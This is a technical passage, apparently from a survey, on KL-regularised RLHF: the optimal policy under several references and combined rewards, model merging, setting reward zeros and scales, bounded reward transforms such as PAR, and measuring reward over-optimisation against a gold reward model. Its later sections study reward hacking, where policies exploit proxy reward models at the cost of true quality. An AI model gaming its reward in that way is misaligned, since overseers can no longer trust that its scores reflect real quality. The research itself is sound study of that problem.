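where p* is the optimal policy's own probability of a correct answer. As p* rises, the effective penalty grows, because a further correct answer adds little when one of the k responses is probably correct already. At β = 0.1, moving from k = 1 to k = 4 lowers the optimal success rate on the 1-in-100 prompt from 0.996 to 0.51, which still gives a 94 per cent chance of success within four attempts. On the one-in-a-million prompt, the optimal rate rises from 0.02 to 0.31.

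Two models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained on school competition mathematics and tested on the harder problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics contest. The gains from training with k = 1 shrank as the number of test attempts grew. Models trained with k above 1 usually gained less on the first attempt, but they overtook the k = 1 models when the test allowed many attempts.

### Several reference policies

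A developer may want to keep a policy close to more than one model, for example a general assistant and a specialist. The objective then subtracts β times a weighted sum of divergences, Σ_i α_i · KL(π, π_i), where the weights α_i add up to 1. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) give the exact solution in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. The weighted sum of log-ratios equals log π − Σ_i α_i log π_i, so the several references act as one, their weighted geometric mean:

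π*(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^α_1 · … · π_K(y|x)^α_K · e^(r(x, y)/β).

A response that any one reference policy rules out has probability zero in the product. Suppose the first reference gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the optimal policy always gives b, whatever the rewards. If the zeros become 0.01 and b falls to 0.19, b still has more than half the probability before the reward is applied. Reversing the divergences to KL(π_i, π) replaces the geometric mean with the ordinary average, which is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the original example, so a response needs nonzero probability under only one reference. The reward also enters the solution through a different formula.

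### From the ideal optimum to a trained model

The derivation allows any distribution over responses, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If π* is not among these, the objective selects the representable policy with the smallest KL(π, π*), averaged over prompts. Practical algorithms also limit the size of each update and normalise rewards. Jia and colleagues note that the resulting updates need not lead to π*.

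GX-Chen and colleagues give an example of the gap, though they present it as support for their argument about the objective. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. But when rewards are equal, the optimal policy should keep the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. So unless the original model almost never answered 2, these runs produced less varied answers than their optimal policies would.

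How fast a policy trains can matter more than the optimum it is training towards. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the reward gap divided by β set to 5,000, 2,000 and 200. All three settings have practically the same optimum, because even a factor of e^200 in favour of correct answers is enough to remove incorrect ones, unless correct answers are astronomically rare under the reference policy. But the runs with larger ratios reached a plateau sooner, while those with smaller ratios learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy.

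*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. Similarly, when Jia and colleagues later removed the penalty from GRPO training of Qwen3-8B with verifiable rewards, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 59.9 to 60.3 per cent. When β is exactly zero, every policy that gives only highest-reward responses is optimal, so which one results depends on the course of training.

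Training also depends on the responses it samples. Jia and colleagues sample eight per prompt. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.01, about 8 per cent of these groups of eight contain one. If it is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 does. The other groups give no information about how to answer correctly, even if the optimal policy has a high success rate.

Bad responses become hard to remove for the same reason. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard methods directly lower a bad response's probability only when they sample it, which happens less often as the policy improves. They trained DistilGPT2, a small, old model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability that a completion contained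 a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that searched for low-reward completions reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

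## How does that policy change when several rewards are combined?

Suppose two people score three possible responses to a prompt, a, b and c. Person 1 gives them rewards of 2, 0 and 1.5, and person 2 gives them 0, 2 and 1.5. They disagree about a and b, but each likes c almost as much as their favourite. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3.

Averaging the two rewards gives 1, 1 and 1.5, and the formula for π* applies to this average as it does to any single reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy assigns probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45 to the three responses.

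A developer who has already trained one policy per person can reach the same result without the rewards. Let π_k be the optimal policy for reward r_k, with the same reference policy and the same β throughout. Each reward then equals β log π_k − β log π_ref plus a constant for the prompt. If the weights w_k add up to 1, the weighted sum is

Σ_k w_k r_k = β Σ_k w_k log π_k − β log π_ref + constant.

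Putting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref and leaves

π*(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^w_1 · … · π_K(y|x)^w_K.

The optimum for a weighted sum is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the individual optima, rescaled to sum to 1. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) both build methods on this result. In the example, the geometric means of the two people's optimal probabilities are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.35. These add up to 0.77, and dividing by 0.77 gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45 again.

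| Policy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's optimum, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Person 2's optimum, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Averaged rewards, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Averaged rewards, β = 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Summed rewards, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Equal mixture of the two optima, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Equal mixture of the two optima, β = 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

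The mixture picks one of the two individual policies at random for each response, so its probabilities are ordinary averages, which stay high when only one policy favours a response. The difference from the geometric mean grows as β falls. Near β = 0, the policy optimised for the averaged reward always answers c, while the mixture answers a or b with equal probability and never answers c. Each person's expected reward is then 1.5 under the averaged-reward policy and 1 under the mixture.

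Summing K rewards gives K times their average. Since the optimum depends only on r/β, summing instead of averaging is equivalent to dividing β by K. In the example, summing at β = 1 selects the same policy as averaging at β = 0.5. This matters when a developer adds a criterion to an existing reward without changing β. If the new criterion mostly agrees with the old ones, summing widens the reward gaps between responses and moves the policy further from the reference. If all responses score the same on the new criterion, summing leaves the policy unchanged, but an equally weighted average shrinks every gap and moves the policy back towards the reference.

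Park and colleagues prove a related result for people who give a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, the researchers' rule for pooling these probabilities is equivalent to a family of reward-aggregation rules that follow from six axioms of social choice theory.

### Two kinds of minimum

A developer who wants to keep the lowest reward high can choose between two objectives. The expected minimum, E_π[min_k r_k], takes the lowest reward for each response and then averages over responses. The minimum of expectations, min_k E_π[r_k], averages each reward over responses and then takes the lowest average.

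Suppose, leaving the KL penalty aside, that response a gives two people rewards of 1 and 0, response b gives them 0 and 1, and response c gives both 0.4. The policy that maximises the expected minimum reward always chooses c, because the lower reward is 0.4 for c and 0 for a and b. The policy that maximises the minimum expected reward instead chooses a and b with equal probability, which gives each person 0.5 on average, even though each response gives one of the two people 0.

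The expected minimum is an ordinary expected reward, with min_k r_k as the reward, so the formula for π* still applies. In the running example, the lowest rewards are 0, 0 and 1.5, and the optimal policy at β = 1 is (0.15, 0.15, 0.69). Coste and colleagues' worst-case optimisation uses this objective, and the soft minimum is a smoothed version of it. FREEHAND instead uses a minimum of expectations, finding the one reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. The expected minimum is never higher than the minimum of expectations, because a different reward function can be the worst for each response.

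*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) maximises the lowest expected reward across groups of people, minus the usual KL penalty. Each expectation is over prompts as well as responses, so a group's high reward on one prompt can offset its low reward on another.

When the rewards are pass-or-fail checks, the lowest reward for a response is 1 only if it passes every check. Developers often want this, but it can be very hard for a policy to learn from. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to complete a program that labels the numbers from 1 to 60 according to whether 3, 11 or both divide them, with a separate check for each number. When they rewarded only programs that passed all 60 checks, the policy never reached a 90 per cent chance of writing a correct program within 512,000 attempts, because a program with one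 mistake got the same reward as one with fifty.

Rewarding the fraction of checks passed had a different problem. Among the numbers checked, only 33 is divisible by both 3 and 11, so a program that is wrong about 33 alone still scores 59/60. After 153,600 attempts, the policy passed 98 per cent of checks on average but had a 0.03 per cent chance of passing the one for 33. A minimum of expectations would have put all its weight on that check. Yamashita and colleagues propose a method that ranks one program above another only if the first passes every check the second passes and at least one more, so it does not combine rewards. This method reached the 90 per cent mark in all five runs after about 100,000 attempts.

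### The minimum of expectations as a weighted sum

The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, since the average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest number. The max-min objective with a KL penalty is therefore

max_π min_λ { Σ_k λ_k E_π[r_k] − β · KL(π, π_ref) },

where the weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. The expression in braces is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

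min_λ max_π { Σ_k λ_k E_π[r_k] − β · KL(π, π_ref) }.

The inner problem now uses a weighted sum of the rewards, and its best score is β log Z for that sum, averaged over prompts. The policy that maximises the minimum of expectations is the optimum for the weighted sum whose weights make this best score as low as possible, so it is also a geometric mean of the individual optima.

In the running example, the two people's rewards are mirror images, so the adversarial weights are equal and the policy is the same as for averaged rewards. The weights differ if the reference policy favours a, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At β = 1, equal weights would then give person 1 an expected reward of 1.50 and person 2 an expected reward of 0.79. The adversarial weights are 0.23 for person 1 and 0.77 for person 2, which give the policy (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) and an expected reward of 1.16 for both people.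 The expected rewards are equal because increasing a person's weight changes the best score at a rate equal to that person's expected reward. If the expected rewards differed, the adversary could lower the score further by moving weight to the person with the lower one.

Wang and colleagues use this result to avoid further reinforcement learning once they have a policy for each reward. Their algorithm searches only for the weights. It samples responses from the reference policy, uses the trained policies' probabilities to estimate how log Z changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower log Z. They first shift the rewards to a common level, because the adversarial weights depend on each reward's zero point, although the optimal policy for fixed weights does not. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they report results comparable to or better than those of MaxMin-RLHF with much less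 computation.

### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives someone a higher expected reward without giving someone else a lower one. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that maximising a weighted sum of the rewards can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but may miss some if each policy must always give the same response to a given prompt.

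The example with c at 0.4 shows why. Among policies that never randomise, always answering c is Pareto-optimal, since switching to a or b would make one person worse off. But no weighted sum selects c, because with weights w and 1 − w, a scores w and b scores 1 − w, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more, while c scores 0.4. If policies may randomise, an even lottery between a and b gives both people an expected reward of 0.5, so c is no longer Pareto-optimal and the weighted sum no longer excludes a Pareto-optimal policy.

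Choosing at random between two policies gives expected rewards on the straight line between theirs, so the attainable combinations form a convex set. Every point on its outer edge maximises some weighted sum of the rewards. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for nonlinear ways of combining objectives in multi-step decision problems. If the combined score always rises when one objective improves and the others stay the same, its optimum is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies, where K is the number of objectives.

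Without a KL penalty, the weights in a weighted sum of rewards can't select a particular mix of a and b. Any weight on person 1 above 0.5 selects a every time, and any weight below 0.5 selects b every time. At exactly 0.5, all lotteries over a and b are tied, so optimising the sum may return any of them. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best that each person could get. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then produce a lottery that selects a with probability 0.7.

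A KL penalty also removes the ties, because the optimum is unique and changes smoothly with the weights. It can still change steeply, though. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, raising person 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability of a from 0.42 to 0.79. The relevant trade-offs are then between penalised scores, which are each person's expected reward minus the shared penalty. These scores are concave in the policy, so maximising weighted sums of them still reaches every Pareto-optimal combination.

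### Combining separately trained policies

Small changes in the reward weights can have large effects, so a developer who offers users a choice of trade-offs may have to train many models. The geometric-mean result suggests that the developer could instead train one model per reward and combine them afterwards.

Shi and colleagues do this as the model generates text, using a method they call multi-objective decoding. For each possible next token, the method raises each policy's probability to the power of that policy's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Users can change the weights without any training, but all the policies must run at once and divide text into tokens in the same way.

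Combining policies token by token only approximates their geometric mean over whole responses, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two policies both begin with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. After B they continue identically, but after A one policy writes X 99 per cent of the time and Y otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The geometric mean over whole responses begins with A only 17 per cent of the time, because the policies disagree about what follows it, whereas sampling from the geometric mean one token at a time begins with A half the time.

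The method also depends on the KL penalty used in training. Without one, person 1's optimal policy in the running example always answers a and person 2's always answers b, so neither policy shows that both people like c. Shi and colleagues prove that, without a suitable penalty, any method that sees only the trained policies and the reference can fail badly. A very small β causes a similar problem in practice. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy for the averaged reward almost always answers c, but person 1's optimal policy answers c only about once in 22,000 responses. The combined policy then depends on probabilities that may be poorly estimated, because training rarely samples those responses.

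*Rewarded soups* is an older method that needs less compute. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tune one network per reward from a shared pre-trained model, then merge the networks into one by taking a weighted average of their parameters. They assume that, on every reward, the merged network earns at least the weighted average of what the separate networks earn. Picking one of the networks at random, with the same weights as probabilities, would earn exactly that average in expectation, so they are assuming that merging does no worse than this random mixture.

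Averaging parameters equals the token-by-token geometric mean only in special cases. If the networks differ only in a linear final layer, averaging their parameters averages the scores they convert into token probabilities, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of those probabilities. Averaging has no such simple effect when earlier layers differ. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two networks behave identically but have opposite signs in two matrices of an attention layer. Averaging these matrices gives zero, which destroys the layer's function.

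In the original experiments with LLaMA-7B, soups came close to joint training on the weighted rewards. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for soups and 0.340 for joint training. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for soups and 1.186 for joint training. On Llama 2 7B, Shi and colleagues found that decoding beat soups by 12.8 per cent in overall reward when they weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally. Decoding fell behind joint training when they balanced harmlessness against humour.

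A later comparison by Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, includes a method that lies between the two. It trains a separate model for each reward, merges them every m steps and continues from the merged model. With plain gradient descent, merging after every step is the same as joint training, because the average of the separate updates is the update for the average reward. Merging only at the end gives a rewarded soup. The average scores, with three equally weighted rewards, were:

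| Task | Joint training | Rewarded soup | Repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Joint training optimises the combined reward directly, so its lower score in these results suggests that it stopped short of its own optimum or ended at a different distance from the reference, not that merging has a better optimum. The summarisation test also gave merging an advantage, because Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the one with the highest reward. For molecules and DNA, the scores cover only each model's Pareto-optimal outputs, not its typical ones.

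*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared merging with joint training on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B model on easy tasks, one on harder tasks and one on both. The joint model completed 16.1 per cent of 168 test tasks, and two merges of the specialist models completed 14.3 and 15.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The joint model did score significantly higher on partial credit, at 0.54 against about 0.45, but McClendon warns against reading much into this because he trained each model only once. The specialists shared one reward and differed only in the difficulty of their tasks, so the similar completion rates are little evidence of how merging would work with conflicting rewards.

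Merging policies can fail even when their rewards are similar. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a test on a simulated running robot, using two policies whose teachers weighted two objectives 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. The policies started from the same initial parameters, but interpolating between them gave no adequate compromise. They were small control policies that, unlike language models, had not been pre-trained. Rame and colleagues had already cautioned that interpolation relies on pre-training to keep the networks close together.

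Two newer methods make the models more alike before merging them. *Merge and Guide* (2025) trains each model on a different blend of the rewards, such as 0.6 of one and 0.4 of another, and *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trains each on a mixture of data that leans towards one domain. If each model were exactly optimal and merging took their geometric mean, blending the rewards first would change nothing, because an equal combination of the 0.6–0.4 and 0.4–0.6 optima is the same policy as an equal combination of the two single-reward optima. Any benefit must therefore arise because the parameter average approximates the geometric mean better when the models are more alike.

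## Does it matter where each reward's zero is set before combining?

Comparisons don't determine where each reward's zero is, but this doesn't matter in a weighted sum. Adding a constant c_k(x) to reward k, even one that differs between prompts, adds w_k·c_k(x) to the total for every response to prompt x, so the KL-regularised optimum stays the same. Centring each reward before adding gives the same result as centring the total, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

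When rewards are combined by taking their minimum, where each reward's zero is set can decide the outcome. Suppose person 1 scores response a at 2 and response b at 0, while person 2 scores them at 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for both responses, so they tie. The table shows the effect of adding 10 to one person's scores, and of centring each person's scores on a reference distribution, μ_ref. The last column gives the probability of a under π* at β = 0.5, with a reference policy that always gives each response probability 0.5.

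| Adjustment | Scores for a (persons 1, 2) | Scores for b (persons 1, 2) | Minimum for a, b | Selected | π*(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| Add 10 to person 2 | 2, 10 | 0, 11 | 2, 0 | a | 0.98 |
| Add 10 to person 1 | 12, 0 | 10, 1 | 0, 1 | b | 0.12 |
| Centre, μ_ref even | 1, −0.5 | −1, 0.5 | −0.5, −1 | a | 0.73 |
| Centre, μ_ref gives b 90% | 1.8, −0.9 | −0.2, 0.1 | −0.9, −0.2 | b | 0.20 |

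Each person's predicted choices are the same in every row, so comparisons between a and b can't show which row is right. Adding 10 to person 2's scores lifts them above both of person 1's, so the minimum always equals person 1's score and person 2 has no influence.

A soft minimum has the same weakness. Park and colleagues combine rewards with the formula (1/α) · log[(1/N) Σ_i e^(α·r_i)], which becomes the mean at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. Adding c to one person's rewards multiplies that person's term by e^(αc), so at α = −1, adding 10 divides their weight by about 22,000. The family is based partly on an axiom called translation independence, but satisfies it only when everyone's rewards shift by the same constant.

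The minimum of expectations also depends on where each reward's zero is set, and *MaxMin-RLHF* does not subtract a baseline from each group's reward. Without a KL penalty, the lottery that maximises the lower of the expected rewards chooses *a* with probability 1/3 in the first row, always chooses *a* in the second, and always chooses *b* in the third.

### Centring before and after combining

Centring each person's rewards before combining them removes the unknown constants. With an even μ_ref, it turns each of the first three rows into the fourth. Centring only the combined reward does not remove the constants. In the second row, the minimum is 2 for a and 0 for b, and subtracting the mean leaves 1 and −1, so a still wins. In the third row, b still wins.

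The aggregation algorithm of Park and colleagues centres rewards after combining them. This cancels a constant shared by everyone's rewards, but not differences between people's levels. If the class of candidate rewards includes such differences, the algorithm has to be pessimistic over all of them. In the example with an even μ_ref, the policy with the best worst case is then an even lottery between a and b, the same as the reference. If the class excludes these differences, the developer has fixed the levels without evidence, through the form of the reward model.

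*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes the same problem in ensembles, where the median and minimum are meaningless if the reward models add different constants to their rewards for the same prompt. The paper adds a penalty to the reward model's loss on the square of the summed rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Even a small penalty fixes these constants. A sufficiently flexible model will give the compared responses to each prompt an average reward of zero, which amounts to centring each model's rewards on the data distribution before combining them.

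Centring replaces arbitrary constants with a choice of reference distribution, and the last two rows of the table show that this choice can also decide the outcome. A centred score is a gain or loss relative to a random draw from μ_ref. If μ_ref gives a and b equally often, person 2 loses 0.5 when the policy always answers a, and person 1 loses 1 when it always answers b. If μ_ref gives b 90 per cent of the time, person 1's expected reward under μ_ref is only 0.2, so they lose just 0.2 when the policy always answers b, whereas person 2 loses 0.9 when it always answers a. The decision switches when the probability of b under μ_ref passes 2/3.

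A developer who sets each reward's zero using an existing model's responses therefore measures gains and losses from what that model gives people now, which protects whoever it already favours. Comparison data can't settle whether that starting point is fair. The choice of zero is less contentious in an ensemble, because nobody's interests depend on which member sets the minimum.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

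Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, build the reference into the meaning of the reward. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Their target at β = 1 is the reference policy's distribution conditional on the response being good. As in the Bayesian account of the KL penalty, the reward must then be the log-probability that the response is good, which under the Bradley–Terry model is

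u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of the reference response.

To combine several properties, they add the transformed rewards. Each transformed reward is a log-probability, so the sum is the log of the product of the probabilities. If judgments of the different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, that product is the probability that the response is good in every respect. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probability 0.99 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness. The centred raw rewards add up to 4.4 for each response, so the raw sum favours neither. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so at β = 1 the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

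The transformation also reduces the reward for further gains above the reference. The slope of log σ(z) is close to 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.05 three units above it. Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.999 and 0.99. At β = 1, optimising the raw reward increases the probability of the better response relative to the other by a factor of 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed reward. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion and 1.1. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart.

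Because of this flattening, lowering the reference value for one property shifts the optimisation towards the others. Wang and colleagues adjust reference values instead of weights. In the two-person example, suppose each person's reference value is their average score under μ_ref. The transformed sum is 0.50 higher for a than for b if μ_ref gives a and b equally often, but only 0.05 higher if μ_ref gives b 90 per cent of the time. If μ_ref always gives b, the sum is 0.05 higher for b. The result still depends on the reference, but it changes less abruptly than with a minimum.

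In their experiments, two reward models scored the responses of a small PaLM 2 model during 20,000 steps of PPO. The reward models had 220 million parameters each and were trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness alone, the reference value was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on that prompt. For harmlessness, it was the reward of a stock refusal. The transformed reward produced more wins than the raw reward at every level of divergence from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

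When Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards, they counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, both in PPO and when they simply picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 samples. It was already ahead at small divergences from the starting model, where a policy has had little chance to exploit the reward models, so they attribute that part of the gain to requiring both properties at once.

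They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Centring alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts for a single reward. The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference value of zero did worse than the raw reward.

### Bounded rewards and other transformations

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue for a reward with both limits. Their method, PAR, averages σ(r − r_ref) over responses sampled from the reference policy. The result, between 0 and 1, is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new response beats a sampled one. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO at β = 0.005 for one pass through the data, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the results with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts:

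| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

In a separate comparison of sigmoid-like functions, centred versions beat uncentred ones, and one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

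The collapse of the raw reward is partly due to the weak KL penalty, since raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The log-sigmoid's low score does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who compared policies at equal divergences rather than after equal amounts of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that good performance lasts longer, so the developer can be less exact about when to stop training.

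Their later tests covered four base models, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, training on the raw reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while training with PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B neither collapsed. Under GRPO, PAR's final win rate on Llama was about 62 per cent, against 52 for the raw reward, but on Qwen3-4B it was slightly lower, at 81 against 84. GRPO does not train a critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward, so these results fit the researchers' view that PAR helps largely by keeping the critic stable. DPO, which needs no reward model, reached a win rate of about 74 per cent on Llama.

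PAR shapes a single reward. If several such rewards were added, a high score on one property could make up for a low score on another. A response with chances of 0.99 and 0.01 of beating the reference on two properties would score 1 in total, the same as a response with 0.5 on both. Adding log-sigmoid rewards instead strongly favours the second response, because the sum ranks responses by the product of their chances, which is about 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

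Bounding a reward before centring it can also stop a model from learning. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on training video generators, tried applying a sigmoid to uncentred scores and then subtracting the average of each group of samples. Most of the transformed scores were so close to 0 or 1 that almost no differences remained, and training stalled. For example, scores of 8 and 10 become 0.9997 and 0.99995, whereas subtracting their average of 9 before applying the sigmoid gives 0.27 and 0.73. *SHIFT* instead keeps the raw scores and limits the size of their differences from the group average.

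Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, set a threshold on the raw reward scale by searching on validation data. In the best setting they found, the threshold is zero, a harmlessness reward r becomes 2r below it and log(1 + r) above it, and the helpfulness reward is unchanged. Excluding ties, a Gemma 2B model trained this way beat one trained on the plain sum in 75 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. Such a search can find a threshold that works on average, but it cannot correct for constants that differ between prompts.

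### Scale

Centring leaves the scale of each reward unchanged, and scale affects even a weighted sum. Tripling person 2's scores to 0 and 3 makes their centred scores −1.5 and 1.5 under an even μ_ref, and the minimum then selects b instead of a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the scale, but only through how consistently people choose, which is not the same as how strong their preferences are. Person 1's scores may be further apart only because person 1 answers carefully and person 2 answers in a hurry.

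One remedy is to divide each centred reward by its standard deviation under μ_ref, so that everyone's rewards have the same spread. In the two-person example, an even reference then gives person 1 scores of 1 and −1 and person 2 scores of −1 and 1, so the two responses tie. With any other reference, taking the minimum selects whichever response is more likely under μ_ref, however strongly either person feels. With more responses, standardising preserves the relative sizes of the differences between one person's rewards, but still removes information about how large those differences are compared with another person's.

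Dividing each reward by its standard deviation is reasonable if the differences in scale are accidental, for example because one reward model trained for longer, or if the developer decides on principle to give everyone's rewards the same spread. It is harder to defend when a small spread is informative. If someone barely distinguishes between the responses, division magnifies the small differences in their rewards, along with any noise. Suppose also that 99 per cent of reference responses score 0 on harmlessness and 1 per cent score −1. The standard deviation is 0.10, so dividing by it makes harmlessness count ten times as much. A developer may want that extra weight, but its size depends partly on how rare harmful responses were, as well as how harmful they were. Division also undermines the log-sigmoid transformation, because σ of a rescaled difference is no longer the modelled probability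 of beating the reference.

Fu and colleagues found a near-zero win rate for standardised rewards, but this is weak evidence about this proposal because they used statistics that changed during training and had only one reward. With one reward, dividing by a fixed standard deviation would only change β. GRPO also has no fixed reference, since it standardises rewards within each group of samples.

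Nash bargaining, which Park and colleagues discuss, avoids the scale problem by maximising the product of each person's gain over their own worst outcome. In the two-person example, a lottery that chooses a with probability p gives expected gains of 2p and 1 − p. Their product is highest at p = 0.5, and tripling person 2's scores does not move this maximum. But the rule sets each person's zero at their worst available response. If a third response scores −3 for person 1 and 0 for person 2, person 1's gain from the same lottery becomes 2p + 3, while person 2's is unchanged. The product is then highest when the policy always answers b, even though the policy never uses the third response.

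## How is over-optimisation measured, and how large is it?

Experimenters must score many policies at many stages of training against a better standard than the proxy reward to find where further optimisation stops helping. Human judgments are expensive here because the differences are often small and each takes many votes to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a larger reward model instead of human judges, and several later groups have adopted their design.

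### The gold-reward design

The larger model, the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A language model generated pairs of responses, and the gold model always labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both scores throughout, though only the proxy score influenced the policy.

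Each reward model's scores were centred on the initial policy to make them comparable. The gold scores were also divided by their standard deviation, so a gold score of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation over the initial policy.

### Best-of-n sampling and its divergence

The experiments optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n needs no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimisation. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the response that scored highest under a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many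 questions form smooth curves.

The divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given response. Best-of-n returns that response n·u^(n−1) times as often as the reference policy does, because any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the returned responses. The divergence is therefore

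KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

This calculation ignores the chance of drawing the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, best-of-100 almost always returns the better one, and its divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. For n = 100, the formula is therefore accurate to within 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 5 in 10 million. This condition often holds for long responses but not for one-word answers. An error in the divergence stretches the horizontal axis of a plot but does not change the gold score at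 a given n, so it cannot create or hide a peak.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence grows roughly as the square of a small change in the policy. They found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning follow different curves. Each curve has two coefficients, g and h (α and β in the paper), which they fitted separately for each method.

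| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d · (g − h·d) | d · (g − h·log d) |
| Slope | g − 2h·d | g − h − h·log d |
| Peak at d = | g/(2h) | e^(g/h − 1) |
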